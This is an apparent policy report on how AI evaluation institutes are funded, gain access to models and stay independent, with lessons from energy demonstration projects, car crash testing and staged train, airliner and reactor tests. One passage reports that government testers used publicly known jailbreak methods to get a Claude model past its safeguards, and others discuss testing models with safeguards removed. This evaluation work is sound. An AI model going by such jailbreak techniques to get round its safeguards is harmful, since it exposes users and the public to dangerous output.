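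Hart warned that the conditions that made termination easier might not last. FutureGen, the largest of the 53 projects, shows how fragile those conditions were. According to ITIF, the Bush administration dropped the original coal plant in 2008 as its estimated cost rose. The Obama administration revived it in a smaller form in 2009, fulfilling a campaign promise by Obama, who was from the state where it was to be built. It dropped the project again in 2015. By GAO's figures, the second attempt cost the government about $200 million.

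GAO recommended reducing the number of projects before committing fully, allowing more time for negotiation and holding projects to their budgets. In early 2026, GAO still listed these recommendations as open. Congress had also not passed the requirement GAO had suggested for regular reports on spending and progress.

### The 2025 cancellations

The 2021 infrastructure law created an Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations within the Department of Energy, much as ITIF had proposed the year before. On May 30, 2025, the Trump administration canceled 24 of the office's awards, worth more than $3.7 billion. The department had been planning to close the office and end nearly half of its awarded funding, according to Axios' *Energy Department scuttles $3.7B in clean-energy projects* (2025). The canceled awards included two for large cement plants and others for carbon capture at gas-fired power plants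 in Texas and California, according to Argus Media's *US cancels $3.7bn in grants for low-carbon projects*.

A larger round followed in October. The White House budget director announced it on the first day of a government shutdown, according to The Business Download. NRDC's *Six Months Later* counts 321 canceled awards in that round and 356 since January 2025, worth $12.5 billion in all. NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the cancellations, takes the figures from a report by former department staff.

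Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the projects canceled in May uneconomic, as S&P Global's *Trump administration cancels $3.7 billion in carbon capture, clean energy awards* (2025) reported. That is plausible for at least some of them, given carbon capture's poor record at coal plants. But Resources' *Terminated Projects at the US Department of Energy Need Evidence* argues that the public has too little information to tell. In 2023 Bergman and colleagues had already criticized the department for releasing almost nothing about how it was selecting hydrogen projects, two of which lost their awards in October 2025. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether a project should have been canceled if they don't know why it was chosen.

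A sponsor that stops a project on evidence should be able to name the milestone the project missed or the cost limit it exceeded. It should have set that standard beforehand and applied it to similar projects. The Bush administration had a cost-based case against FutureGen in 2008. The Department of Energy has published too little about its 2025 cancellations for outsiders to check its reasons.

Governments can also stop a project because they no longer support its purpose. Carter's worry about plutonium was such a reason, and no result from the reactor could have settled it. Elected officials have the right to make such decisions, but they should state the real reason. If they call a sound project uneconomic, later engineers and investors may needlessly avoid the technology. Firms that have seen awards canceled without explanation will probably also want stronger guarantees next time, which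 makes their contributions less informative.

### The opposite danger for AI institutes

AI evaluation institutes have little of the protection that kept Clinch River alive. They test software, so they have no construction sites and few contractors, and hardly any legislator's constituents would lose jobs if one closed. They are more likely to have their funding cut, as alternative energy programs did after the oil price fell.

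The American center is the more vulnerable of the two leading institutes. It has changed its name twice since 2025 and has no permanent leader. The British institute has much more money, but its extra £120 million has no stated time period. That would be £60 million a year over two years, or £24 million a year over five.

An institute that can't count on next year's money will struggle to keep its specialists, who can earn more elsewhere. It will also avoid long studies, such as repeating the same test on several generations of models. Managers who have to ask a minister for money every year may hesitate to publish a result the minister won't like.

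Cohen's account of why scientists build big projects suggests that an institute unsure of its future might build something large to protect itself. A large computing center that provides local jobs would be hard to close, and its running costs could crowd out the research.

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody acts | Record in energy | Use for an AI institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Money normally lapses at the end of the year | Clinch River survived years of close votes | One bad year can end the institute |
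| Fixed term | Money continues to a set date, then stops | The stimulus deadline ended weak coal projects but rushed their selection | Suits permanent staff and long studies |
| Stage gates | Money stops until the project passes a review | Leaders overrode the gates on coal projects | Suits individual testbeds |

The best arrangement is probably for a government to fund an institute's core staff for five years, with a review in the fourth, and pay for each large testbed separately through stage gates. An institute with £40 million a year might keep £25 million for the core and put £15 million into testbeds. If a testbed went over budget, its managers could not take money from the core, and closing a testbed would not endanger the institute. Cohen suggested a similar separation between science and technology development.

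### A rule for stopping or extending a testbed

Suppose an institute wants to test whether AI agents can safely operate a water company's control room. It builds a full copy of the control system without connecting it to real pumps. The project has £20 million over 42 months, in three stages.

| Stage | Time and money | What the testbed must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 months, £3 million | Two teams separately score the same 100 trial runs and agree on at least 90 |
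| First tests | 12 months, £6 million | The water regulator has usable results on at least four models from three developers |
| Full program | 21 months, £11 million | At least two outside bodies have used the results in a decision |

The agreement would set out the following rules before the project starts:

1. If the testbed meets its target for a stage, the money for the next stage follows without a new vote. After the final stage, meeting the target qualifies it to apply for another term.
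2. If it misses a target, it gets one extension of up to six months, costing no more than 10% of that stage's budget.
3. If it misses again, it closes. The institute keeps the unspent money for other testbeds, so its managers have less reason to defend a weak one.
4. If the forecast total cost rises by more than 25%, spending on new work stops until outside reviewers decide whether the project is still worth finishing.
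5. If a developer or another government withholds a model, the clock stops. The British testers' 17 days without access in September 2026 would not have counted against them.
6. A minister can end the testbed at any time for policy reasons, but has to publish the reason and pay for six months of work to finish the analysis and hand over the data.

None of the targets depends on how well the agents do. A testbed succeeds whether it shows that every agent floods the imaginary town or finds no serious faults. The targets don't depend on sales either, because shale gas would have failed a sales test for years.

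The cost limit would have forced a review of Clinch River in 1974, when the estimate rose from $699 million to $1.7 billion. The 10% limit would have capped spending on the four unbuilt coal facilities at about $190 million, instead of $472 million.

The percentages are only a starting point, and an expensive, unfamiliar testbed may need looser ones. Enforcement matters more, because the Energy Department already had sensible limits and its own leaders set them aside. Every exception should therefore be reported to the legislature's auditor within a month, with the name of the official who approved it. Managers may also choose targets they are sure to meet, so the water regulator, which needs the results, should help write them.

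## Giving testers access and keeping them independent

A testbed with secure funding still has to obtain the products it tests. If manufacturers supply them, they can influence the result by choosing which example to send, or prevent the test by sending nothing. Car safety testers mostly avoid this problem by buying their own cars.

### How car safety testers get their cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency, has crash-tested new cars since 1978 under its New Car Assessment Program, which now rates them from one to five stars. Each year NHTSA picks models that it expects to sell well, along with some that have a new structure or better safety equipment. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005) explains that the agency then buys the base model from ordinary dealerships and hands it to contractors to crash. It leases cars for rollover tests,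 which do not destroy them. In fiscal year 2004 the program ran 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests on a budget of $7.7 million. NHTSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the belief that manufacturers supply the cars "a common misperception".

NHTSA buys the base-model cars it tests from dealerships, so they are close to what a typical buyer gets. A carmaker that supplied its own test car could pick the best one off the production line, or send a version with optional airbags that few customers order. NHTSA also doesn't need the carmaker's permission, so a company that disliked last year's rating cannot withhold this year's car.

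The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, also buys cars from dealers. According to the institute's *About our tests*, a manufacturer that wants a test outside the regular schedule reimburses the institute for the car. Manufacturers therefore pay only for extra tests they request.

Testers who buy their cars can't test a model until it is on sale. Federal safety standards partly make up for this delay, since every new car must meet them, but manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA checks only some of them.

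The ratings program also relies on manufacturers for some information. In its *Request Letter* for the 2021 model year, NHTSA asked them for set-up instructions at least three weeks before each test. It recommended driver-assistance features, such as automatic emergency braking, based on the manufacturers' own test data. It also accepted their data on the risks of side airbags, but said it would run random checks. Random checks let an agency that can't test everything keep manufacturers unsure which of their claims it will test.

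### Buying access to an AI model

A government tester can buy access to a released AI model by opening a paid account under an ordinary name. This is the closest equivalent to buying a car from a dealership, and it protects the tester from receiving a specially prepared version. But the developer of a closed model can change it between tests.

Testers who buy the product also get it too late to prevent harm on the day of release, and they can test it only with its safeguards on. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester does not learn whether it could. To find out before release, testers need the developer's help.

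| What the tester gets | What it can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public version, through a paid account | How the product treats ordinary users | Available only after release |
| Early version, before release | Faults the developer can still fix | The developer may change the model afterward |
| Version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Shows nothing about how strong the safeguards are |
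| Model internals, meaning the weights and the activity inside the model | Whether retraining can strip out the safeguards, and some of what drives the model's answers | Developers rarely allow it, and a theft from the tester could release the model for good |

Testers can use access supplied by the developer before a model's release, then repeat some of their tests afterward through a paid account. If the early version completed 30 of 100 hacking tasks and the public version completes 45, the developer has changed something in between.

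### Agreements between companies and institutes

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. NIST announced at the time that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes the institute's first results, published in November 2024, from tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used publicly known "jailbreak" methods, which get around a model's safeguards, to obtain answers that the model should have refused to give. The institute published this unflattering finding even though the developer had supplied the model, so dependence on a developer for access does not always silence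 a tester.

The center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated its earlier ones to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

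NIST did not announce how many days the testers get, whether they may examine model internals, how long the agreements last or who may end them. Because the arrangements are voluntary, a company could probably end its cooperation by not sending its next model. The British institute also depends on voluntary cooperation, as it found when it went 17 days without access in September 2026.

The length of access matters as much as the type. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on the 30th of the month and gives testers an early version on the 10th. If it sends an improved version on the 22nd, the testers get 20 days of access but only eight with the model the public will use. Agreements should set a minimum number of days with the final version.

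### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Much of it tells federal agencies to strengthen their own computer systems. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with frontier models, meaning the most capable models at any given time. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary process for developers:

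1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides where the threshold lies and which models pass it.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
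3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

The order therefore places requirements only on federal agencies. It also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers three days is within the order's terms. The order counts the window back from release to the partners, which could come before public release, although some press reports described it as the last 30 days before public release.

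According to a White House official cited in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the agencies completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. The government has shared the text only with the companies involved. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, writes that the tests assess whether models can carry out cyberattacks. They do not replace CAISI's own, broader testing.

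On August 4, officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House announced no agreements afterward, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Attendance therefore does not prove that a company is taking part. Uninvited companies did not know what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A smaller developer would therefore have had trouble deciding whether to join.

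A company may also doubt that it is free to refuse. In June, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen their security. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials then worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the order a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

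The administration's main argument for a voluntary system is that heavy regulation would slow American companies down. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the White House contrasted its approach with the Biden administration's, which it considered top-down, and said it was working "hand-in-hand with American industry". Keeping the test questions secret is also easy to defend, because developers could train their models on any the government published.

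Critics object to combining secret rules with voluntary participation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the system could miss a dangerous model: a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about AI models would be a target for hackers. The order came with no new money, and an understaffed tester may have to rely on the developer's explanations.

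The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. This leaves room for favoritism, since early access to a powerful model could be commercially valuable.

### How testers come to depend on the companies they test

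The most important thing a developer gives a tester is access to the next model. A tester that publishes a harsh report may worry about getting that model late or with fewer engineers to help, even if the developer never threatens it. By contrast, NHTSA can give a car one star and still buy the same company's cars the following year.

Free computing credits can skew a test even if the developer never withdraws them. A testbed that can afford only 200 runs but accepts credits for another 1,800 will tend to design its study around those credits. It may then test the donor's model far more thoroughly than rival models, which could make the donor's model look worse or better. A tester that accepts credits should at least give every model the same number of runs.

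Staff also move between institutes and companies. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute. Institutes need such people, since hardly anyone else has experience of building and testing very large models. Former employees also know where a company's tests are weak, but they may still own shares in it, and current testers may hope for a job there. The usual remedies in other fields would suit AI institutes too. Staff can declare or sell their shares, stay off their former employer's models for a set period, and report job offers from any company whose models they are testing. A small institute will find it hardest to keep staff off a former employer's models, because it may have only one specialist in a subject.

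Contractors can have conflicts of interest too. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026, came out of a research agreement that Scale and the US center announced in February 2025. Some of the arrangement favored independence. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop, and experts with doctorates reviewed the questions. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, said that the government should analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

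Scale's commercial interests could compromise its independence. It builds tests for private companies as well as governments, and Fenkell said Scale could build similar benchmarks in any other area the government cares about. A finding that models often answer risky questions is useful to the public, but it also helps a company that sells tests. In June 2025, four months after Scale and the center announced their partnership, Meta, which develops AI models that compete with those Scale tests, paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive.

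The same company helped write the DualChem questions and produced the scores. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but the center could cheaply address the conflict by having its own staff rerun a few of the models, including one from Meta and two from its competitors. It could also add a clause to future agreements requiring contractors to report a change of ownership and letting the government take the work elsewhere.

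When a tester runs a closed model, even secret test questions go to the developer's servers. The developer could store them and use them in training, unless the agreement forbids it. For the most sensitive questions, a tester can ask the developer to install the model on government computers.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, check the NSA's standards. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and specialist staff. The extra review would take time. The centers are also less independent of the government, because they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to catch technical mistakes, but a government that wanted a particular answer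 could put pressure on them.

### Four ways to secure access

Governments can ask for access, sign a contract for it, make it a condition of buying the product or require it by law. The options differ mainly in what a company loses by refusing.

| Basis for access | Example | What a company loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | The joint commitment of September 2026 | Some reputation |
| Contract | CAISSI's testing agreements | The benefits of the agreement, and possibly damages if it breaks a promise |
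| Condition of public purchase | A clause in a federal contract for AI services | Sales to the government |
| Legal duty | The European Commission's power to request access to general-purpose models | Money, if the law provides for fines |

Voluntary commitments are quick to make and need no legislation. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centered on independent audits and strong internal controls. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, considers this kind of self-regulation a positive step that leaves open questions. One of them should be who chooses and pays the auditors, because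 an auditor that a company can replace has a reason to be lenient.

Brookings' case for voluntary testing rests partly on NIST's experience with facial recognition. Since 2017 NIST has ranked the accuracy of algorithms that developers chose to submit. Buyers use the rankings to compare products, so developers with accurate algorithms gain by taking part. The incentive is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, because developers would not want to advertise a high score for helping an amateur make a poison, and the leading ones already have plenty of customers.

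A contract can be much more specific than a public promise. It can set how many days of access testers get, which versions the company must supply and how much notice it must give before it withdraws. Confidentiality terms may also make a developer more willing to hand over a model without safeguards. But the company has to agree to every term, and a tester that needs access may accept terms that are too weak.

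The government could refuse to buy a model unless the developer had given testers a minimum period with it. This condition would give the government something to bargain with. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that large technology companies were offering safety ideas to keep their federal contracts, which suggests that they value the business. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, also directs national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to agency staff. The condition would not affect a company that sells nothing to the government. The agency that wants the model may also press for an exception, much as Energy Department leaders waived their own milestones for coal projects.

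A legal duty covers every developer the law applies to, including those that don't want to cooperate. It also lets testers criticize a company without fear of losing access. A Biden executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defense, to make developers share test results, but Trump revoked the order on returning to office. An act of Congress would be harder to undo. One bill before Congress in 2026 would require some AI models to be evaluated before deployment. Another, a July Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST.

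Supporters of voluntary testing argue that companies would cooperate less if testing were compulsory. A developer under legal orders might provide only what the law required and have lawyers, not engineers, deal with the testers. Testers could lose informal warnings about strange behavior, and possibly access to model versions without safeguards. This is a serious concern because testers need a lot of help to run an unfamiliar model properly, and a badly set-up test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

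Car safety suggests that a regulator can both compel companies and cooperate with them. Manufacturers face heavy penalties and recalls if their cars break federal standards, yet NHTSA still asks them for help with its ratings tests. The comparison is limited because NHTSA can get a car without the manufacturer, while an AI tester often can't get a model without the developer. Anthropic worked with the government after the June export controls, but it had little choice because it needed to get its products back on sale.

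A government could combine law and contracts by writing only the minimum into law. The law might require developers to supply the final version of any model above a certain capability, with and without safeguards, at least 15 working days before release. Developers would have to do this even if they were in a dispute with the testers. Contracts could cover everything else, such as engineers' time, access to internals and the exchange of research.

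### Judging whether a tester was independent

An outsider can ask the following questions about any published test of an AI model. If the tester does not answer one, it is safest to assume the less reassuring answer.

1. How did the tester get the model? If the developer supplied it, did the tester repeat any of the work on the version that the public uses?
2. Which version did it test, and which safeguards were on?
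3. How many working days did it have with the final version, and who set the deadline?
4. Could the developer have stopped the test, or withheld its next model, without paying a penalty?
5. Who chose the risks to test and wrote the questions? Did the developer see the questions beforehand?
6. Who paid for the work, including computing credits and engineers' time? Did every model get the same number of runs?
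7. Does the tester, or any contractor it used, have a developer among its owners or customers? A stake held by a competitor of the tested company counts too.
8. Did anyone work on a former employer's model or own shares in a company under test?
9. Could the developer change the report before publication? Correcting facts and removing dangerous details are reasonable, but the tester should have the final decision on its conclusions.
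10. Does the body that set the standard also decide who meets it?
11. Does the government want a particular answer, for example because it promotes its own country's AI industry?
12. Has anyone with different funding repeated any part of the test?

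## Designing a test that can fail

An independent tester with good access can still run a test that settles nothing. The test may be too easy for the product to fail, or the people running it may never have agreed on what would count as failure. Engineers ran into both problems in 1984, when they staged two crashes for the cameras. In Britain they drove a train into a nuclear fuel flask that they were almost certain would survive. In California they crashed an airliner to test a safer fuel, and when the crash did not go to plan, experts disagreed about what it meant.

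### The train and the fuel flask

The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales, sent spent nuclear fuel by rail to Sellafield for reprocessing in flasks, thick steel boxes a little over two meters across. International regulations required a flask to survive tests including a 9-meter drop onto an unyielding surface, followed by 30 minutes in a fire at 800°C. Like most operators, the board used scale models and calculations to prove that its flasks met these requirements. This did not reassure members of Parliament, trade unionists and local councils, so the board decided to crash a full-size train into a full-size flask.

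The Central Electricity Generating Board's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), a brochure and data pack for the guests, called the crash "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise". The crash was meant to show the board's confidence in the flasks, so it is a clear example of a demonstration.

On July 17, 1984, about 2,000 people watched from grandstands beside a test track at Old Dalby in Leicestershire, and television carried the crash live. Engineers had laid a wagon on its side across the track, with its wheels removed and a 48-tonne flask in its cradle. The joint between the flask's lid and body, its weakest point, faced the train. The flask held steel bars in place of fuel, and water at several times the normal pressure. A 140-tonne locomotive pulling three coaches had eight miles to reach 100 mph. The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*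 explains that the engineers could have stopped the train if it had been too slow or anything else had cast doubt on the results. Sensors on the flask measured its deceleration, the strain in its lid bolts and the pressure inside.

The crash wrecked the locomotive and left the flask with a gouge in its lid. *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project* (Blythe, Hart and colleagues) gives the measured forces, and *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) reviews the whole program. The board had given its guests predictions beforehand, so anyone could compare them with the results.

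| | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force, compared with the 9-meter drop | About half | 39% (29 meganewtons against 75) |
| Distance the flask traveled | About 130 m, from model tests | 55 m |
| Leakage | None | Pressure fell by 0.3%, barely more than the gauge could detect |

The engineers therefore expected the crash to be only about half as severe as a drop that a full-size flask had already survived in public that March. According to The Railway Magazine, the crash used the same flask. The engineers had also calculated that the number of coaches would not affect the peak force, so the three coaches added more to the spectacle than to the test. Afterward the board acknowledged that the crash had only confirmed its model tests, at much greater expense. The crash cost £1.6 million of the four-year program's £4 million.

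Most of the useful engineering came from the rest of the program, which included more than 100 tests of parts and models. The team started with simple steel wedges and cones, moved on to flasks at one-eighth, one-quarter and one-half scale, and then dropped a real flask. The peak deceleration in the 9-meter drop was 164 g at full scale, 151 g at half scale and 156 g at quarter scale, so the models predicted the overall impact well. They predicted some details less well. Small models of welded plate structures understated the damage to full-size ones, and the gaps between lid and body did not scale reliably in simplified test boxes.

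The March drop also had a clear pass mark. Separate seal tests had shown that, even after heating like that of the regulatory fire, the lid could lift about 2 millimeters all the way around without the flask leaking more than is allowed before a normal journey. After the drop, every gap was well below 2 millimeters. An outsider could have checked the gaps with a feeler gauge, but people watching the crash on television could see only that the flask was intact.

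### The airliner and the fuel

When an airliner crash-lands, its wing tanks can tear open. The escaping fuel forms a fine mist, which a spark can turn into a fireball. In the 1970s chemists developed an additive that makes kerosene resist misting, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered requiring airlines to use it. To see whether the treated fuel worked in a real crash, the FAA and NASA spent $11.8 million crashing an old Boeing 720 by remote control at Edwards Air Force Base, California, in a project called the Controlled Impact Demonstration.

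The FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987) explains how tests of seats, windows, flight recorders and computer models of fuselage breakup were added to the flight. The FAA gave the fuel test top priority. To choose a realistic crash, the team reviewed 933 accidents from 1959 to 1979 and studied the 175 survivable ones.

The aircraft was supposed to land on its belly with its wings level. It would then slide into eight steel blades that would cut open the tanks, and continue through gravel and rows of lamps that could ignite the fuel. If the additive worked, there would be no large fireball.

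Jet engines could not burn the treated fuel as it was, because it could clog their filters. Each engine therefore had a device called a degrader, which turned the fuel back into something close to ordinary kerosene just before the engine burned it.

The team made 14 preparatory flights with safety pilots on board. The remote pilot practiced 69 approaches but broke them off at 150 to 200 feet. In November 1984 a review committee recommended looser targets to give the pilot a better chance of meeting them, and the team agreed, judging that this should not compromise the project's goals. The final flight was on December 1.

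| | Looser target | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 145 to 155 knots | About 150 knots |
| Rate of descent | 15 to 20 feet per second | 17 to 18.5 feet per second |
| Landing point | At most 75 feet long or 125 feet short | First engine hit 410 feet short; fuselage 281 feet short |
| Distance from the center line | 15 feet | 34 feet |
| Heading | Within 1 degree | 13 degrees to the left |

The aircraft began drifting sideways at about 500 feet. Below 150 feet, the rules required the pilot to continue because the recorders and cameras had started. At the planned rate of descent, that left about nine seconds before impact. The aircraft was still rolling from side to side when its left outer engine hit the ground. It swung left as it slid, and a blade meant to strike the wing went into an engine on the right side, which stopped within about a third of a turn. Fire broke out a tenth of a second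 later.

The first fluids to burn included engine oil, hydraulic fluid and fuel that the degrader had already converted back to ordinary fuel. Then the right wing failed and poured more fuel onto the burning engine. Flames covered the fuselage for about nine seconds and died down, leaving the painted markings readable. But blades had also cut into the fuselage, and burning fuel had entered the cargo hold. The fire in the hold burned up through the cabin floor, and firefighters needed more than an hour to put it out.

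Experts drew different conclusions from the crash. The FAA thought the fuel had given limited but significant protection. It planned to repeat the conditions in the laboratory and to estimate what share of survivable accidents resembled this one, which was probably the most important question. Hayduk (1986), in *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration*, wrote that the crash was much more severe than planned, and that most people considered it unrepresentative of the crashes in which the fuel would help. NASA's fact sheet *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) concludes that the fuel was ineffective against the fire. The FAA dropped its plan to require the additive.

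The summary report gives the targets for the landing but no rule for interpreting a crash that missed them. If the team had agreed in advance that a heading error of more than, say, 5 degrees would void the fuel result, the argument might have been about whether to pay for another test. Instead, the additive's supporters could say that the crash was an unfair test, and its opponents could say that real crashes don't meet planned conditions either.

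### What the cabin data taught

When the aircraft crashed, 97% of the sensors were working, and the onboard cameras survived inside insulated boxes. Researchers had put dummies in almost all of the 75 seats and fire-resistant layers on the cushions in alternate rows. In the part of the cabin where the fire left enough to compare, the protected cushions were in better condition than the ordinary ones next to them. This comparison worked well however badly the aircraft landed, because neighboring rows went through nearly the same fire.

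Other experiments produced less information. Researchers had alternated ordinary windows with fire-resistant ones in the same way, but the fire came through the floor, so they learned nothing about the windows. Only three of 25 emergency lights stayed attached to the seats, and the FAA concluded that lights needed mechanical fasteners as well as glue. The digital flight recorders lost data at forces a passenger could survive. They also took some readings too rarely even though they met existing regulations, so the FAA decided the regulations had to change.

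The fire also ruined much of the comparison between the computer models and the wreckage. The models were designed for a level, straight landing, so the FAA had to start building a new model of the crash that actually happened.

The team considered a cabin fire unlikely and had put no instruments on board to measure heat, smoke or poisonous gas, so investigators had to estimate survival from film. Smoke blocked the view in the forward cabin about five seconds after the aircraft stopped, and farther back after about 20 seconds. The investigators estimated that about a quarter of 113 people might have escaped. The test preparations probably made the smoke spread faster, because technicians had removed lining panels from the sides of the cargo hold to install sensors and wiring and had not put all of them back.

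NASA's fact sheet says the crash helped the FAA write rules on fire safety, but the FAA issued its rules on seat cushions and floor lighting on November 26, five days before the crash. The effect on seat strength is clearer. The Los Angeles Times' *Data From Crash-Landing Test Cited* reported in 1985 that the FAA would propose stronger seats for new aircraft, partly because of the crash data, which supported three years of earlier research.

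### Harry Collins on public experiments

Collins and Pinch (2002) examine the two crashes together in *Crash!*. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguishes an experiment from a display. In an experiment, nobody is sure of the outcome, and specialists usually argue afterward about whether the experimenters did it properly and what it measured. The organizers of a display have practiced it until it is nearly certain to work.

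Television viewers cannot tell an experiment from a demonstration, because they do not see the choices that specialists would argue about. Collins worries that a public display encourages lay people to draw a firmer conclusion than the experts would. After the staged train crash, the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said on camera that anyone who remained unconvinced was "not going to be convinced by anything".

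The flask crash fits this argument well. Greenpeace objected that the board had chosen a stronger flask than many in use, that a wagon without wheels would slide instead of digging in, and that a locomotive's nose is softer than a bridge support. The board's own documents confirm that the flask was new, of a type then replacing the original design, and that the wagon had no wheels.

The engineers had surveyed the routes for bridges, tunnels and rock faces, and estimated the chance of a flask falling more than 20 meters onto rock at about one in 100 million per year. But this work was in technical papers, which a viewer would have needed to read to know how much the crash proved. The crash also could not show how a damaged flask would fare in a fire, although the regulations consider impact and fire together.

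The crash still helped public relations. Garside's *Operation Smash Hit!*, a note for the National Railway Museum, reports that the critics were mostly silent afterward. One protester at the track objected that Sellafield leaked radioactive material into the sea, which no crash could have disproved.

The airliner test supports Collins in the opposite direction. Viewers saw a fireball and could easily conclude that the additive was useless, while specialists were still arguing about degraded fuel and the angle of the wing. But the lay view deserves more credit here. The FAA called the crash survivable, a technical term meaning roughly that the cabin stayed in one piece and the forces were bearable. Representative William Carney, who had watched the crash, told the FAA's administrator that nothing would convince him it was survivable. The FAA itself estimated that about three-quarters of the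 people on board might not have got out, so Carney was closer to what passengers would mean by "survivable".

Collins is right that film of a crash is poor evidence for a general claim about safety. Agencies should still test in public, because a private crash would have let the FAA describe the result however it liked. An agency that publishes its prediction and pass mark before the test gives outsiders something better than the film to judge by. The British board deserves credit for publishing its predictions, although few of the millions who saw the crash are likely to have read them.

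### Reactor tests in Idaho

American reactor engineers had more freedom to let things go wrong because they worked in a desert. At the government's testing station in Idaho, scientists from Argonne National Laboratory built a small boiling-water reactor called BORAX-I. When they ejected a control rod from the core to make the power surge, the water boiled and shut the reaction down by itself. In 1954 they decided to test the limits of this protection by ejecting the rod hard enough to destroy the reactor.

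Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* reports that the crew worried a control rod might stick and spoil the show for visitors, so it ejected the rod with all the force available. The reactor exploded with the force of three or four sticks of dynamite and threw debris more than 100 feet into the air. The violence of the explosion surprised Walter Zinn, Argonne's director. Earlier surges had sent up white clouds of steam and water, but this cloud was black and full of debris, including a control rod and a large sheet of plywood. Everyone took cover when the radiation counters reacted.

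The test was meant to find a limit, so a pass mark would not have made sense. The scientists learned that above a certain threshold, a power surge could cause a steam explosion instead of stopping itself by gently boiling the water. They built a reactor twice the size a short distance away and ran hundreds more experiments. The audience probably influenced the design, since the crew might have used less force without one.

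Engineers could not destroy a commercial power plant to test its emergency cooling. In the worst accident they planned for, a main cooling pipe would break and water would rush out of the reactor. They relied on computer programs to predict whether emergency cooling water would then reach the fuel in time. In small Idaho experiments in 1970 and 1971, which used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel, much of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. This unwelcome surprise made a test with real fuel more urgent.

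The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, or LOFT, was a working reactor that engineers built to lose its coolant repeatedly. It produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 in a large commercial plant. Analysts recorded their computer programs' predictions before each test. In the first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear heat, in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than predicted because water rewetted the rods within seconds.

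The low temperature was good news for safety, but it also meant that the programs had missed something. Researchers then checked the favorable result by using other experiments to test whether the temperature sensors on the outside of the rods had helped to cool them.

### Why the prediction comes first

Almost any result looks reasonable once somebody has explained it. If the LOFT analysts had run their programs after the test, they could have adjusted a few settings until the output matched, and nobody would have noticed that the programs left something out. Recording the prediction before the test prevents this, because the analysts cannot change it to fit the result.

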